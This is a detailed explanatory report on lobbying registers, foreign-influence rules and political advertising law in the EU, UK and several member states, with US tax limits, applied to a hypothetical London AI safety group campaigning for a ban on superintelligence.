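The usual argument against requiring MEPs to meet only registered groups is that they have a free mandate. EU law protects their right to act without instructions from anyone, and a rule on whom they may meet could interfere with that right. MEPs may also want to hear from small local groups that have never heard of the register. The same objection does not apply to the Commission's managers, because they are civil servants. However, a rule for MEPs could exempt constituents and small groups and still cover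 organisations with paid lobbyists, and Parliament already requires its members to publish their meetings despite the free mandate.

Those records are less useful than the Commission's. MEPs logged 63,518 meetings between the start of their term in mid-2024 and April 2026, almost as many as in the entire previous five-year term. But only just over half of MEPs consistently use an organisation's official name from the register. Kergueno's organisation appears under at least three names, and such inconsistency makes it hard to match meetings with budgets or types of organisation. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* adds that many MEPs describe a meeting only as an "exchange of views" or "informal discussion".

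When Parliament approved the agreement in 2021, it regretted the limited scope for the Council and asked for any revision of the Commission's rules to include senior staff, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament approves new rules for a common mandatory Transparency Register*. The Commission extended its rules to all its managers three and a half years later. The agreement was due for review by July 2025, and a working group of the three institutions discussed possible changes. The working group's minutes and recommendations have been on the EU Transparency Register website since November 2025, but the 2021 text remains in force.

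### The dispute over NGO funding

In 2025 the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, on the centre-right, objected that the Commission had given grants to environmental NGOs whose work plans included lobbying MEPs. In June the leaders of the political groups agreed, with support from parties further to the right, to set up a working group to scrutinise EU funding of NGOs. Groups on the left and in the centre opposed it.

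The critics mainly argue that the Commission should not pay outside organisations to press Parliament for the Commission's own policies. NGOs and their supporters reply that the EU treaties require the institutions to hold regular dialogue with civil society, and that public-interest groups could not compete with industry without the funding. They also object to an inquiry that singles out NGOs when companies receive EU funds too.

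All registrants, including companies, must declare EU grants that contribute to their running costs, so the public can see which lobbying organisations receive them and how much they receive. The register does not contain the work plans that caused the dispute, so it settles only part of the argument. Under the 2021 agreement, submissions that an organisation makes on the basis of an EU grant agreement do not count as lobbying.

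The auditors also raised a concern about private money in their 2024 report. Table.Media's *Court of Auditors* (2024) explains that an NGO with outside funders could avoid financial disclosure by claiming to represent only its own interests or those of its members. It would then fill in the companies' section of the form, which asks for lobbying costs but not donors. Belga News Agency's *Court of Auditors warns of inadequate rules for lobbyists at European institutions* reports that the auditors wanted better checks for this reason.

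The London group takes no EU grants, so the argument in Parliament hardly affects it, but it could be tempted to use the gap that the auditors found. If it ticked "own interests", it would disclose a cost band instead of two donors' names. It shouldn't do so under the current guidelines, because a body that promotes its own interests still counts as non-commercial if its main purpose is non-commercial. In practice, the rule depends on the Secretariat noticing a wrong answer.

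### Who gets meetings with the Commission

Registration allows officials to meet a group but does not oblige them to. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) reports Table.Media's analysis of meetings with commissioners' cabinets. NGOs had 16% of the meetings under the current Commission, down from 22% during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as president. Individual companies had 40% and trade associations 29%. In the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplifying EU law, businesses and professional associations had 84% of the meetings and NGOs 7%.

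The Good Lobby, which campaigns for more equal access, links the fall to the Commission's shift from environmental policy towards competitiveness. That is plausible, since green groups were prominent in the earlier debates. The figures cannot show whether officials turned down more requests from NGOs or NGOs made fewer. A short courtesy call also counts as one meeting, the same as a long negotiation.

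In Kergueno's wider count, which includes managers as well as cabinets, NGOs also had 16% of the 27,523 meetings held between December 2024 and April 2026. This is less than their 27% share of registered organisations. It amounts to about 4,400 meetings for some 4,700 registered NGOs, or an average of roughly one each in 17 months. Meetings were unevenly distributed, with 500 organisations of all kinds accounting for 47% of them. Of the 100 organisations with the most access, 84 represented corporate interests.

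## National lobbying registers and the planned EU law on lobbying for foreign governments

The EU Transparency Register covers only lobbying of the EU institutions. If the London group's Brussels staff visit Berlin to ask the German government to support a ban on superintelligence, German lobbying law applies. A campaign for an EU law usually needs such visits, because national ministers vote on EU laws in the Council.

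Almost two thirds of EU member states require some form of lobbying registration, according to Dialer (2026) in *Regulation of 'Foreign' Lobbying in the EU*. Spain's government approved the country's first national lobbying rules only in 2026, by decree-law, according to Giufrè (2026) in *Spain got its first Lobbying Regulation*. National systems differ in whom they cover and what they publish, and the EU has proposed common rules only for lobbying on behalf of non-EU governments.

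### Germany

The Bundestag introduced internal rules for registering lobbyists in 1972, before any other parliament in what is now the EU. The current compulsory register dates from January 2022, and a stricter version of the law took effect in March 2024.

In Germany, an organisation must register if it lobbies regularly, intends to lobby on a lasting basis, lobbies for clients as a business, or makes more than 30 lobbying contacts in three months. The law covers contact with members of the Bundestag and their staff, ministers, and ministry officials down to heads of division. It applies to an organisation's own employees as well as hired consultants. ControlAI would have to register to run a programme of briefings for members of the Bundestag, whereas its briefings for ordinary MPs in the UK are not officially recorded.

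Registered organisations must state what they spend on lobbying, name the laws they want to influence and upload their main position papers. They must also name any donor whose gifts in a financial year exceed both €10,000 and 10% of all gifts received. The London group would have to name the American foundation and its large individual donor, as it would in Brussels. Deliberate breaches can bring a fine of up to €50,000.

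The only donor listed in ControlAI's entry appears to be its own British company, so the entry does not show who funded that company. The Future of Life Institute's entry is more informative because its main donor is a separate organisation.

### France

France has two registers, both run by the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, an independent body that also checks politicians' asset declarations.

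The general register comes from a 2016 anti-corruption law. An organisation must join if lobbying is the main activity, or a regular activity, of one of its directors, employees or members. The implementing decree treats ten contacts in 12 months as regular, and counts only contacts that the lobbyist initiates. Because the law includes members, it can apply to an association that relies on volunteers.

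Each year, registered organisations report the subjects they lobbied on, the kinds of official they approached and the range their spending fell within. They do not have to name the officials or their own donors. Failing to report is a criminal offence, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €15,000.

A law of July 2024 created the second register, which covers foreign influence and opened in October 2025. It applies to anyone who tries to influence French policy on the orders, at the request, or under the direction or control of a "foreign principal", to promote that principal's interests. Foreign principals are governments outside the EU, bodies that those governments control or provide with more than half their funding, and political parties from outside the EU. The activity can be contacting officials, communicating with the public, or collecting or handing out money.

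France's test is wider than the test in the British scheme for foreign powers, because a request alone can be enough. An ordinary private American foundation is not a foreign principal, so the London group could spend a grant from one on lobbying in Paris without joining this register. The group would need to check again whether it had to register if the foundation received most of its money from the US government and asked the group to approach French ministers on its behalf.

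### Ireland

Of the three countries, Ireland has the lowest threshold for registration, under its Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015. A single communication can be enough if it concerns policy, legislation or public money, goes to an official listed in the Act, and comes from a type of body the Act covers. The Act covers advocacy bodies, which exist mainly to take up particular issues, if they have at least one employee. It covers most other employers only if they have more than ten. It generally does not cover groups made up entirely of volunteers.

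The listed officials include ministers, members of both houses of parliament, local councillors, special advisers and senior civil servants. They also include Ireland's MEPs, so a campaigner who meets one in Brussels may have to report the meeting on the Irish register.

Lobbyists on the Irish register file returns three times a year, naming the officials they contacted, the subject and the result they wanted. This makes the register much better than the German one for finding out who lobbied whom. But it gives no information about donors, so the London group's American grant would not appear on it, though consultants must name their clients. A late return usually costs €200, while serious offences, such as knowingly giving false information, can lead to two years in prison.

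| Register | What triggers registration | In-house staff | Donors named | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Regular or lasting lobbying, lobbying for clients as a business, or more than 30 contacts in three months | Covered | Those giving more than both €10,000 and 10% of all gifts | €50,000 fine |
| France, general | Lobbying as someone's main activity, or ten contacts in 12 months | Covered | None | One year in prison and a €15,000 fine |
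| France, foreign influence | Trying to influence policy for a foreign principal | Covered | The foreign principal | Three years in prison and a €45,000 fine |
| Ireland | One relevant communication by a body in a listed category | Covered | None | Two years in prison |

The French fines in the table are for individuals, and organisations can face five times as much.

A group that campaigned in all three countries and Brussels would have to follow four timetables and keep four sets of records. It would also publish different facts in each place, and the German register would be the best source on who funded its Irish campaign.

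### The proposed directive

In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive (file number 2023/0463) to harmonise the rules on lobbying for third countries. These are countries outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They include the United States and, since Brexit, the United Kingdom.

Governments outside the EU increasingly hire consultants to lobby in Brussels instead of relying on diplomats, according to The Irish Times' *Why foreign governments are paying lobbyists to make their case in Brussels* (2026). The EU register already requires consultants to name such clients. The planned directive would extend disclosure to lobbying of national, regional and local authorities, and make disclosure a legal duty instead of a condition of access.

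According to the European Parliament, the EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, supported the proposal's aim in April 2024 but found its definition of lobbying too complex for individuals and small businesses. MEPs adopted their position on 27 November 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions.

The member states took another year to agree a negotiating position, which they did on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that negotiations between the Council and Parliament will now begin. The directive is therefore not yet law, and even after a deal each member state would have to write it into national law. Ireland chaired the Council when it reached its position, although the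 Irish parliament, like Hungary's, had objected that the EU should leave the matter to member states.

### Who would count as lobbying for a foreign government

Under the Commission's text, anyone who provides a lobbying service to a "third country entity" would have to register. The term covers foreign governments and public authorities, and any public or private body whose actions can be attributed to them, including a company in the EU or an EU citizen. Such a body would also have to register if it did comparable lobbying itself, so a government could not avoid the rules by using a company it controls. Diplomats doing their official work would be exempt.

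Whether an organisation's actions are attributed to a foreign government would depend on the circumstances. The Commission's recitals, which explain the law and guide courts, mention ownership, contracts, instructions and the government's role in the country's economy. A private foundation does not become part of the American state merely because it is American or shares the US government's aims.

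The European Parliament replaced "third country entity" with "third country sponsor" and gave more detail about control. Its *Report on the proposal for a directive* (2025) bases control on whether a sponsor can guide an organisation's strategy or major decisions, for example through rights over its assets or board. The report would require clear evidence for any finding of attribution. These additions help a private foundation with an independent board. A body such as the National Endowment for Democracy would remain a hard case because it is a private American foundation but depends mainly on money from Congress.

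The texts also differ over which activities count. The Commission included meetings, advertising, position papers, opinion polls and grassroots campaigns. Parliament kept most of these but removed grassroots initiatives from its list. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation* (2025), a compromise draft circulated in June, limited the definition to communication with public officials. Under that draft, a foreign government could pay for adverts urging Germans to oppose an AI treaty without anyone having to register, as long as nobody contacted an official. The member states clarified the definition again before agreeing their final position, which may therefore differ from the draft.

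### Payments and grants

Payment matters under the directive partly because of its legal basis. The EU is using its power to regulate the internal market, so the Council of the EU concluded that the lobbying the directive covers must have a link to economic activity. The Commission therefore defined a lobbying service as one normally provided for payment, which can be in cash or in other forms, such as debt relief, a tax exemption or free office space.

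A grant counts as payment only if the recipient gives lobbying in return. The Commission's recitals exclude core funding that an organisation would have received whether or not it carried out specific lobbying. Parliament kept this exclusion and explicitly mentioned civil society organisations. The Council draft moved it into the articles, where it has more legal force.

The Council draft also added a recital protecting lobbying that an organisation does for its own established objectives and not on a foreign government's behalf. This could matter if a Canadian government programme gave the London AI safety group €50,000 to press the EU for a treaty the group already wanted. The Commission's wording would probably treat the grant as payment, because it would be related to lobbying and the group would not have received it otherwise. The recital would give the group a good argument that it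 was lobbying for itself, though a court might put more weight on the article, which contains no such exception.

The table applies the three texts to possible funding sources for the London group's campaign in the EU. It uses the Council draft of June 2025. The answers are an interpretation of the texts, since no court has considered them.

| Source and use of the money | Commission, 2023 | Council draft, 2025 | Parliament, 2025 |
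|---|---|---|---|
| Private US foundation, general grant | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Private US foundation, grant for lobbying | Not caught unless a government is behind it | Not caught unless a government is behind it | Not caught unless a government is behind it |
| Foreign government, general grant | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Foreign government, grant for lobbying the group already wanted to do | Probably caught | Arguably not caught | Probably caught |
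| Foreign government, payment to lobby officials for it | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Foreign government, payment for public adverts promoting its policy | Caught | Not caught | Caught |

The American foundation's £600,000 would therefore not require the London group to register under any of the three texts. This would be true even if the foundation paid specifically for meetings with EU officials, because it is not acting for a government. But the British government would count as a foreign one. If a UK agency paid the group to promote British standards for testing AI to officials in Paris, the group would have to register.

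### One registration for the whole EU

A lobbyist covered by the directive would register in the member state where it has its main base and receive a European Interest Representation Number, valid across the EU. Under the Commission's text, the lobbyist would quote this number when contacting officials. A body from outside the EU would appoint a legal representative in a member state and register there. If the London group ever took on work covered by the directive, it could register in Belgium through its planned Brussels office.

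The public would see the foreign government's name, the main aims of the lobbying and a range for the yearly amount. The registration number would not replace registration for ordinary lobbying, so the group would still need its entries in the EU and German registers for its own campaign.

The Commission wanted all member states to apply the same rules, but both Parliament and the Council would let them set stricter ones. The Council draft would also let a country ask a group registered elsewhere for more information. This would weaken the main practical benefit of the number, since a lobbyist could register once and still face different questions in several countries.

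The Council would link the national registers so that a lobbyist's home country automatically notified the other countries where the lobbyist planned to work. The country whose officials were lobbied would monitor compliance and enforce the rules. Parliament also wants a public website where people can search every register in all the EU's official languages.

### The Hungarian ruling

Civil society groups fear that governments could use the directive against organisations they dislike, as some have done with "foreign agent" laws. Such laws usually impose an official label on organisations that receive money from abroad. Georgia's 2024 law, for example, required organisations that received more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power.

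Hungary passed a milder law in 2017. Associations and foundations that received more than 7.2 million forints a year from abroad (then just over €20,000) had to register as organisations supported from abroad. They had to display that description on their websites and publications and give the authorities details of their larger foreign donors. A court could ultimately dissolve an organisation that refused to comply.

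The European Commission took Hungary to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled against the law in June 2020. The court held that the law unjustifiably restricted the free movement of capital, which EU law protects even when the money comes from outside the EU, and breached the rights to privacy, data protection and freedom of association. It accepted that transparency about the funding of influential organisations can be a legitimate aim. But Hungary had treated all foreign support above the threshold as suspect, whatever the recipient did with it, and the duties and the label were likely to deter donors.

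This ruling protects American funding of campaigns in the EU. A member state could not lawfully require every AI safety group with an American grant to carry a special label. It could still ask for donors' names under rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign money, as Germany does.

### The "foreign agent" objection and the reply

The directive's duties arise from lobbying for a foreign government, not from receiving foreign money, and its supporters argue that this distinguishes it from the Hungarian law in the respect that mattered most to the court. Parliament added a recital contrasting the directive with foreign agent laws, which Parliament says the EU has consistently condemned. According to La Milano's *The EU introduces new rules to make third-country lobbying transparent* (2025), Adina Vălean, the MEP in charge of the directive, defends it as a way for citizens to know who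 influences their laws without criminalising anyone.

The texts contain several safeguards against labelling. National registers would have to present entries neutrally, and independent authorities would supervise the system. A lobbyist could ask for details to stay private if publication would endanger someone. Parliament would require a warning before any penalty. It also wants authorities to ensure that registration has no direct or indirect harmful consequences, whereas the Council draft calls only for them to minimise the risk of stigma.

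After the committee vote in October 2025, Civil Society Europe, a network of non-profit organisations, still objected that the compromise did not explain "third country sponsor" and that a new exemption for civil society's part in policymaking was unclear. It also thought no amendment could fully prevent misuse. The full Parliament then approved the same text (Power, 2025, *European Parliament Approves Position on Foreign Interest Representation*).

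The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* warns that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey could present the directive as EU backing for their own campaigns against "foreign agents". They could do this even if the directive worked well inside the EU, since few people would compare the legal definitions.

Civil Society Europe also expects the directive to do little against foreign interference. A government is unlikely to register its bribes or the secret campaigns it funds. In the scandal over Qatar's alleged bribery of MEPs, the money reportedly passed through human rights organisations in Brussels. A register could still help investigators, because a missing entry is easier to prove than a bribe, but it would mostly provide information about lobbyists who obey the law.

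On the wording alone, the supporters have the better argument. None of the three texts requires an organisation to register because it received a private foreign grant, and the Hungarian ruling would make it hard for a government to add such a rule. The objection about enforcement is stronger. Hungary's law was in force for three years before the court ruled, and Hungary did not repeal it until 2021, so a small organisation could lose its donors before a similar law was removed.

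The Council's changes increase this risk. Its position removes the upper limits on penalties and lets each country decide what kind to impose, whereas the Commission proposed only administrative fines. It also gives enforcement to the country being lobbied, so a group based in Dublin could have to answer to a hostile government elsewhere. The 2025 draft appears to drop the Commission's condition that an authority have reliable information about a breach before it demands records. The London group might then have to show its American grant agreement to prove that no government was behind it, even though the grant would not require registration.

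## Rules on paid advertising in the UK and the EU

The London group also wants to buy adverts urging people to write to their representatives. British law bans such adverts from television and radio but allows them online. EU law allows them in any medium if they carry a label, but Meta and Google no longer accept political adverts in the EU.

### The ban on television and radio

Section 321 of the *Communications Act 2003* bans television and radio adverts by bodies whose objects are wholly or mainly political, whatever their content. It also bans broadcast adverts by any advertiser that are directed towards a political end or connected with an industrial dispute.

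"Political" here covers much more than party politics. It includes trying to change the law in the UK or abroad, and trying to influence the decisions of governments, public authorities or people who hold office under international agreements. It also includes trying to influence public opinion on a matter of public controversy in the UK, so an advert warning that superintelligence could escape human control might be political even if it mentions no law. The ban applies all year round. The only exemptions are for the government's public service adverts and the free broadcasts given to parties and referendum campaigns.

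A group that gives up charitable status is still subject to the ban and loses some freedom to advertise. A charity cannot have political objects, so it may advertise a first-aid course on television, but not call for a change in the law. The London group has political objects, so it could not advertise anything there, even T-shirts. If its founders set up a separate research charity, that charity could advertise its own non-political work.

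Ofcom enforces the ban, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) does not decide whether a broadcast advert is political. According to Radiocentre's *Political Advertising*, radio stations need advance clearance for any advert that might be political because of its content or the advertiser's aims, including adverts from humanitarian charities. The ban also applies to popular causes. In 2005 Ofcom found that adverts for Make Poverty History, an anti-poverty campaign, broke the rules (Prosser, 2005, *`Make Poverty History' Advertisements Breach Rules against Political Advertising*).

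### Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom

Animal Defenders International, a London group, campaigns for laws against using animals in commerce, science and leisure. In 2005 it wanted to broadcast a 20-second advert against keeping and exhibiting primates. The advert showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. It offered viewers a £10 information pack and mentioned no law. The body that cleared television adverts rejected the advert because the group's objectives were mainly political.

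The group argued that the ban violated its freedom of expression, but the High Court and a unanimous House of Lords ruled against it. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. Both sides accepted that the ban restricted free expression, so the judges had to decide whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society.

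The majority asked whether Parliament had acted within its discretion in making a general rule, not whether this advert would have done harm. They gave considerable weight to how thoroughly Parliament, several specialist bodies and the British courts had examined the ban. Parliament had passed the Act without a dissenting vote.

The majority accepted that the government could try to stop wealthy interests from buying an advantage in public debate. The ban applied only to paid political adverts on radio and television, so the group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet and appear in discussion programmes. The group had proposed an exemption for social campaigners outside election periods, but the majority thought that rich organisations could set up campaign groups as fronts, and could get round a spending cap by setting up many of them. They also thought that judging adverts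 one by one might lead to litigation and accusations of bias. European countries had no common approach to the problem, which gave Britain more room to choose its own.

Five of the dissenting judges pointed out that in 2001 the Court had ruled against an essentially identical Swiss ban. They thought careful debate in Parliament did not lower the standard for restricting speech. Nobody had shown that Animal Defenders was rich enough to dominate broadcasting. In their view, the ban protected small groups from unequal competition by preventing them from competing at all.

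Judge Tulkens, joined by two other judges, including the Court's president, added that a company could use animals in television adverts to sell its products, while a group that objected could not advertise in reply. Similarly, an AI developer can promote its chatbot on British television, but ControlAI cannot buy a television advert about the dangers of AI. The developer could not buy one opposing a ban on superintelligence either, so the law treats them alike on policy. However, only the developer can use television adverts to shape how people see the technology.

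The most dated part of the majority's reasoning is about the internet. The majority saw no evidence that online media were influential enough to make special rules for broadcasting unnecessary. A court might well find such evidence now. But the growth of online media also gives campaigners a better alternative to television, provided that the platforms accept their adverts. If the main platforms stopped accepting them in Britain, the case for the broadcast ban would be weaker.

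### Online and printed adverts in the UK

Britain has no equivalent ban online or in print. Adverts that mainly aim to influence voters in an election or referendum are exempt from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules. The ASA's *Political advertising* traces this exemption to a decision by the industry's code-writing committee after the 1997 election, and applies the same test to parties, charities and interest groups. An advert asking people to write to their MP about superintelligence would probably not be exempt, because it does not ask for votes. The London group should therefore have evidence for any factual claim in it, although the ASA would not check the same claim in an advert for a candidate.

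Some political material needs an imprint. On printed election material, it must give the names and addresses of the printer, the promoter (whoever arranges publication) and anyone the promoter is acting for. Printed material counts as election material if people could reasonably see it as meant to help or harm a party or candidates at an election.

The Elections Act 2022 introduced imprints for digital material. A paid online advert from any advertiser needs one, at any time of year, if its main purpose is to increase or reduce support for a party, candidate or elected politician, for a group of them who share a policy, or for one side in a referendum. The imprint gives the names and addresses of the promoter and anyone the promoter is acting for. If the imprint cannot reasonably fit in the advert, it must be easy to reach from there, for example through a link.

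Unpaid posts need an imprint only if they are about an election, a referendum or a petition to remove an MP, and come from a party, a candidate, an elected politician or a registered campaigner. The Representation of the People Bill would extend this duty to campaigners that spend too little to register, as Rycroft explains. If a small volunteer group posted a list recommending candidates who support a pause in AI development, it would then have to identify itself.

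An imprint does not have to name whoever paid for the advert. The London group's imprint would give its own name and address but not the American foundation's.

### The proposal to ban foreign-funded adverts

Rycroft's fourteenth recommendation was an outright ban on foreign-funded adverts aimed at UK voters. The £700 limit for foreign campaigners applies only in the regulated period, so at other times they can spend any amount. He argued that even £700 can now reach a large audience, because political messages can spread cheaply online. He also wanted imprints to show who had paid, and the imprint rules to cover influencers paid to promote political views.

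In its July 2026 reply to Rycroft, the government agreed with the aim but put off legislation. It said that new restrictions in the EU and Canada had made major platforms much less willing to carry any political adverts. If the same happened in Britain, a measure against foreign money would also stop British groups from advertising. The government promised proposals "in due course" that would not unnecessarily burden small British campaigners. It accepted the ideas about payers and influencers in principle, and may be able to implement them through secondary legislation, which ministers can make without a new Act.

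The comparison with the EU only partly supports the delay. The EU's rules on labels and personal data apply to all political adverts, whereas Rycroft's ban would apply only to those with foreign money behind them. But someone would still have to find out where each advertiser's money came from, and a platform might prefer to refuse all political adverts. The ban's effect would also depend a lot on how it defined "foreign-funded". A rule based on who buys the advert would not affect the London group, which is a British company, but a rule that traced the money could stop it from using its American grant.

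### What counts as political advertising in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers posters and newspapers as well as online adverts, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Adverts by or for parties and politicians count as political unless they are purely private or commercial. An advert from anyone else counts as political if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from local councils to the EU.

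The advert must therefore be both capable of having such an influence and intended to have it. Its link to the vote or law must be clear and substantial, judged by features such as its wording, sponsor, timing and audience. An advert calling for changes to the AI Act while MEPs were debating them would easily qualify. The London group's case is less certain, because it wants a law that nobody has yet proposed in Brussels. But the group exists to obtain that law and is using its advert to ask readers to press legislators for it, so a regulator would probably treat the advert as political.

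Before the rules began to apply, Eva Simon, writing for the civil liberties network Liberties, warned that this vague definition could cover advocacy campaigns and ordinary civic discussion. The Commission did not publish its guidelines until 8 October 2025, two days before the rules applied, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

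Unpaid posts by a group or its supporters do not need a label. Each paid political advert must have a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and any election or legislative process the advert concerns. A longer notice, in the advert or easy to find from it, gives the dates, the amount spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside the EU.

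The notice must also name anyone other than the sponsor who pays for the advert, so it would name the American foundation if the foundation paid the publisher directly. If the London group paid from its general funds, the notice would show that the money came from outside the EU but would not name the foundation.

Sponsors must declare truthfully whether an advert is political, and publishers must display the information. National authorities can fine either up to 6% of its annual income, budget or turnover. For the London group, with its £1 million budget, the maximum would be about £60,000.

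### Targeting and foreign sponsors

The regulation also limits the use of personal data to choose who sees an online political advert. The data controller must have collected the data directly from the people concerned, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. It also bans profiling people by sensitive characteristics such as political opinions, religion or health, and targeting anyone known to be at least a year below voting age.

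The London group could not use a bought list of people who had read about AI, even if those people had agreed to receive other marketing. It could still place an advert beside a news article about AI, because this need not involve readers' personal data. It could also email its newsletter to all its subscribers, but the newsletter exemption would not cover using personal data to select some of them for a special political message.

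In the three months before an election or referendum, only three kinds of sponsor may buy adverts about that vote: EU citizens, permanent residents from outside the EU who have the right to vote in it, and organisations established in the EU that nobody from outside the EU, other than such residents, ultimately owns or controls. Neither the British group nor a Belgian subsidiary it controls could therefore buy an advert telling Belgians which candidates to choose.

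This rule depends on ownership and control, not on funding, so an independent Brussels association with an American grant could buy the same advert unless national law was stricter. The rule also covers only adverts about the vote itself, so the London group could run an advert about a proposed EU law during a national election campaign if it did not try to influence the election.

### Meta and Google leave the market

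None of these rules forbids political advertising, but the largest platforms decided to stop selling it in the EU. GRIP's *Meta to ban political ads in EU due to incoming TTPA rules* reports that Google announced its decision in 2024 and Meta followed in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped accepting political adverts on 6 October 2025.

Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty, and objects that the rules restrict how advertisers reach their audiences. *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025), a post on Meta's developer site, calls the complexity "untenable" for advertisers and platforms. The consent rule is probably a large part of the problem, because social platforms normally use personal data to decide who sees each advert.

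TikTok and LinkedIn also refuse political adverts, according to *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* (Calabrese, 2026), a guide for campaign groups. Google mostly follows the EU's definition of political advertising. Meta also refuses adverts on "social issues", even if they don't concern a law or an election, so it can reject a group's advert that complies with EU law.

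Calabrese reports that Facebook froze some groups' existing campaigns and that Meta's national offices gave inconsistent advice. Groups may be able to ask people in adverts to donate to a named organisation, but not to "support our work on climate change". Some now advertise branded merchandise instead of their policies. Others depend on online fundraising and fear having to lay off staff without it. The platforms also closed their public libraries of political adverts, which makes campaigns harder for researchers to study.

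These reports are credible, but they rely on campaigners' own accounts, and Calabrese does not say how many groups or how much income the withdrawal affected. Nor do they show that the law made the withdrawal unavoidable. Campaign groups have still lost access to some of the cheapest ways of reaching people who do not already follow them.

### Testing one advert

Suppose the London group makes a short video with the message "Tell your representative to ban superintelligence".

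British television channels could not show the advert because the group's objects are political. A charity could not place it on the group's behalf either, because the advert seeks a change in the law.

The group could run the same video on Facebook in Britain. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* allows political adverts if the advertiser obeys the law and completes Meta's authorisation process where required. The video would probably not need an imprint, because the group is asking people to contact a politician, not to support or oppose one. If the group added that a named MP had refused to back a ban, the advert could look like an attack on that MP and might need an imprint. Including one from the start would take almost no effort.

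In the EU, the group could lawfully run the video as a paid ad with the right label, but Meta would refuse it. Meta might still refuse it if the group removed the request to contact a representative, since it could treat the danger of AI as a social issue. The group could instead post the video without paying to promote it, or look for a newspaper, news website or billboard company willing to sell it space and handle the label.

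Changing the message or the advertiser can change the result, as the table shows. The answers are an interpretation of the rules.

| Advert and advertiser | UK television | Facebook in the UK | Facebook in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vote for candidates who support a ban", from the London group | Banned | Allowed with an imprint and any checks Meta requires; the cost may count towards election limits | Meta refuses it |
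| "Donate to us", from the London group | Banned because of the group's objects | Allowed, perhaps after Meta's checks | Possibly accepted if it does not mention the cause |
| "Take our free course on how AI works", from a research charity | Probably allowed if the course is balanced | Allowed | Probably accepted |

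## How US-funded organisations operate under these rules

American law restricts the invented London group's use of its £600,000 grant more tightly than British or EU law does. The US tax authority has direct power over the foundation but not the group, so the foundation has to write American conditions into the grant agreement.

### American limits on lobbying and elections

A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. Most charities can choose a spending test instead of this vague standard. Under the test, a charity can spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly costs on lobbying, plus 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with costs of $2 million could spend $250,000, and one with costs of $17 million or more could spend the full $1 million. A charity can spend no more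 than a quarter of its allowance on urging the public to contact legislators.

The limit also covers lobbying of foreign legislatures. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled in 1973 that foreign laws count as legislation, so when an American charity asks an MEP to amend a bill, that counts as lobbying.

Under US law, lobbying means taking a position on specific legislation, either with the people who make it or by urging the public to contact them. Work on how officials apply an existing law generally does not count. *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), MP of the Week's web page of the Italian MEP's declared meetings, lists one with the Future of Life Institute on 4 February 2025 about implementing the AI Act, and another the next day about the AI Liability Directive, which was then a proposal. The first meeting was probably not lobbying, but the second probably was if the institute took a position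 on the directive.

A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates, and lawyers usually read this ban as covering foreign elections. British law lets any foreign campaigner spend up to £700 on regulated activity, but under that reading a 501(c)(3) could not spend even that on adverts asking people to vote for candidates who support a ban on superintelligence.

Many large American funders are private foundations, which are 501(c)(3)s that usually get their money from one person, family or company. They have no lobbying allowance. A private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly approved it can owe 5%. The foundation may still give unrestricted money to an American public charity that lobbies. It may also fund a project that includes lobbying, up to the cost of the project's non-lobbying work. If a public charity plans a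 $200,000 project that includes $50,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $150,000.

### Two routes for a grant abroad

Before funding a non-profit abroad, a private foundation must either establish that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity or take responsibility for how the recipient spends the money.

For an equivalency determination, a qualified tax adviser examines a foreign body's governing document, activities and finances, and advises in writing whether it would pass the American test for a charity. If it would, the foundation can give it unrestricted grants. PauseAI Global has a determination from NGOsource, a service that makes them for American funders. PauseAI says this lets foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants) support it efficiently.

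The London group would almost certainly not qualify as a 501(c)(3). An organisation is ineligible if only legislation can achieve its main aim, and the group's stated aim is to get a statute passed. PauseAI Global has a better case because its formal goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, which research and public education could also serve.

Alternatively, the foundation can exercise expenditure responsibility, which means it investigates the recipient, signs a written agreement with it, collects reports on the spending and reports the grant to the IRS. The recipient may not use any of the money for lobbying or elections. If the recipient is not a charity, it must also keep the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes.

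The London group could therefore spend the £600,000 on safety research, testing or balanced public education. Only the £400,000 from individuals could pay for briefing MPs on the ban, drafting amendments or buying adverts that urge people to write to Parliament. British electoral law would let the group spend an unrestricted foreign grant on election adverts, but a private foundation could not give the group one.

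Policy research is less restricted. A report that sets out the facts fully and fairly may reach a conclusion about a bill without counting as lobbying, as long as it does not directly urge readers to contact legislators. The Charity Commission applied a similar standard to the Legatum Institute's paper on Brexit. The foundation could therefore pay for a study that compared a ban with licensing and liability and favoured a ban.

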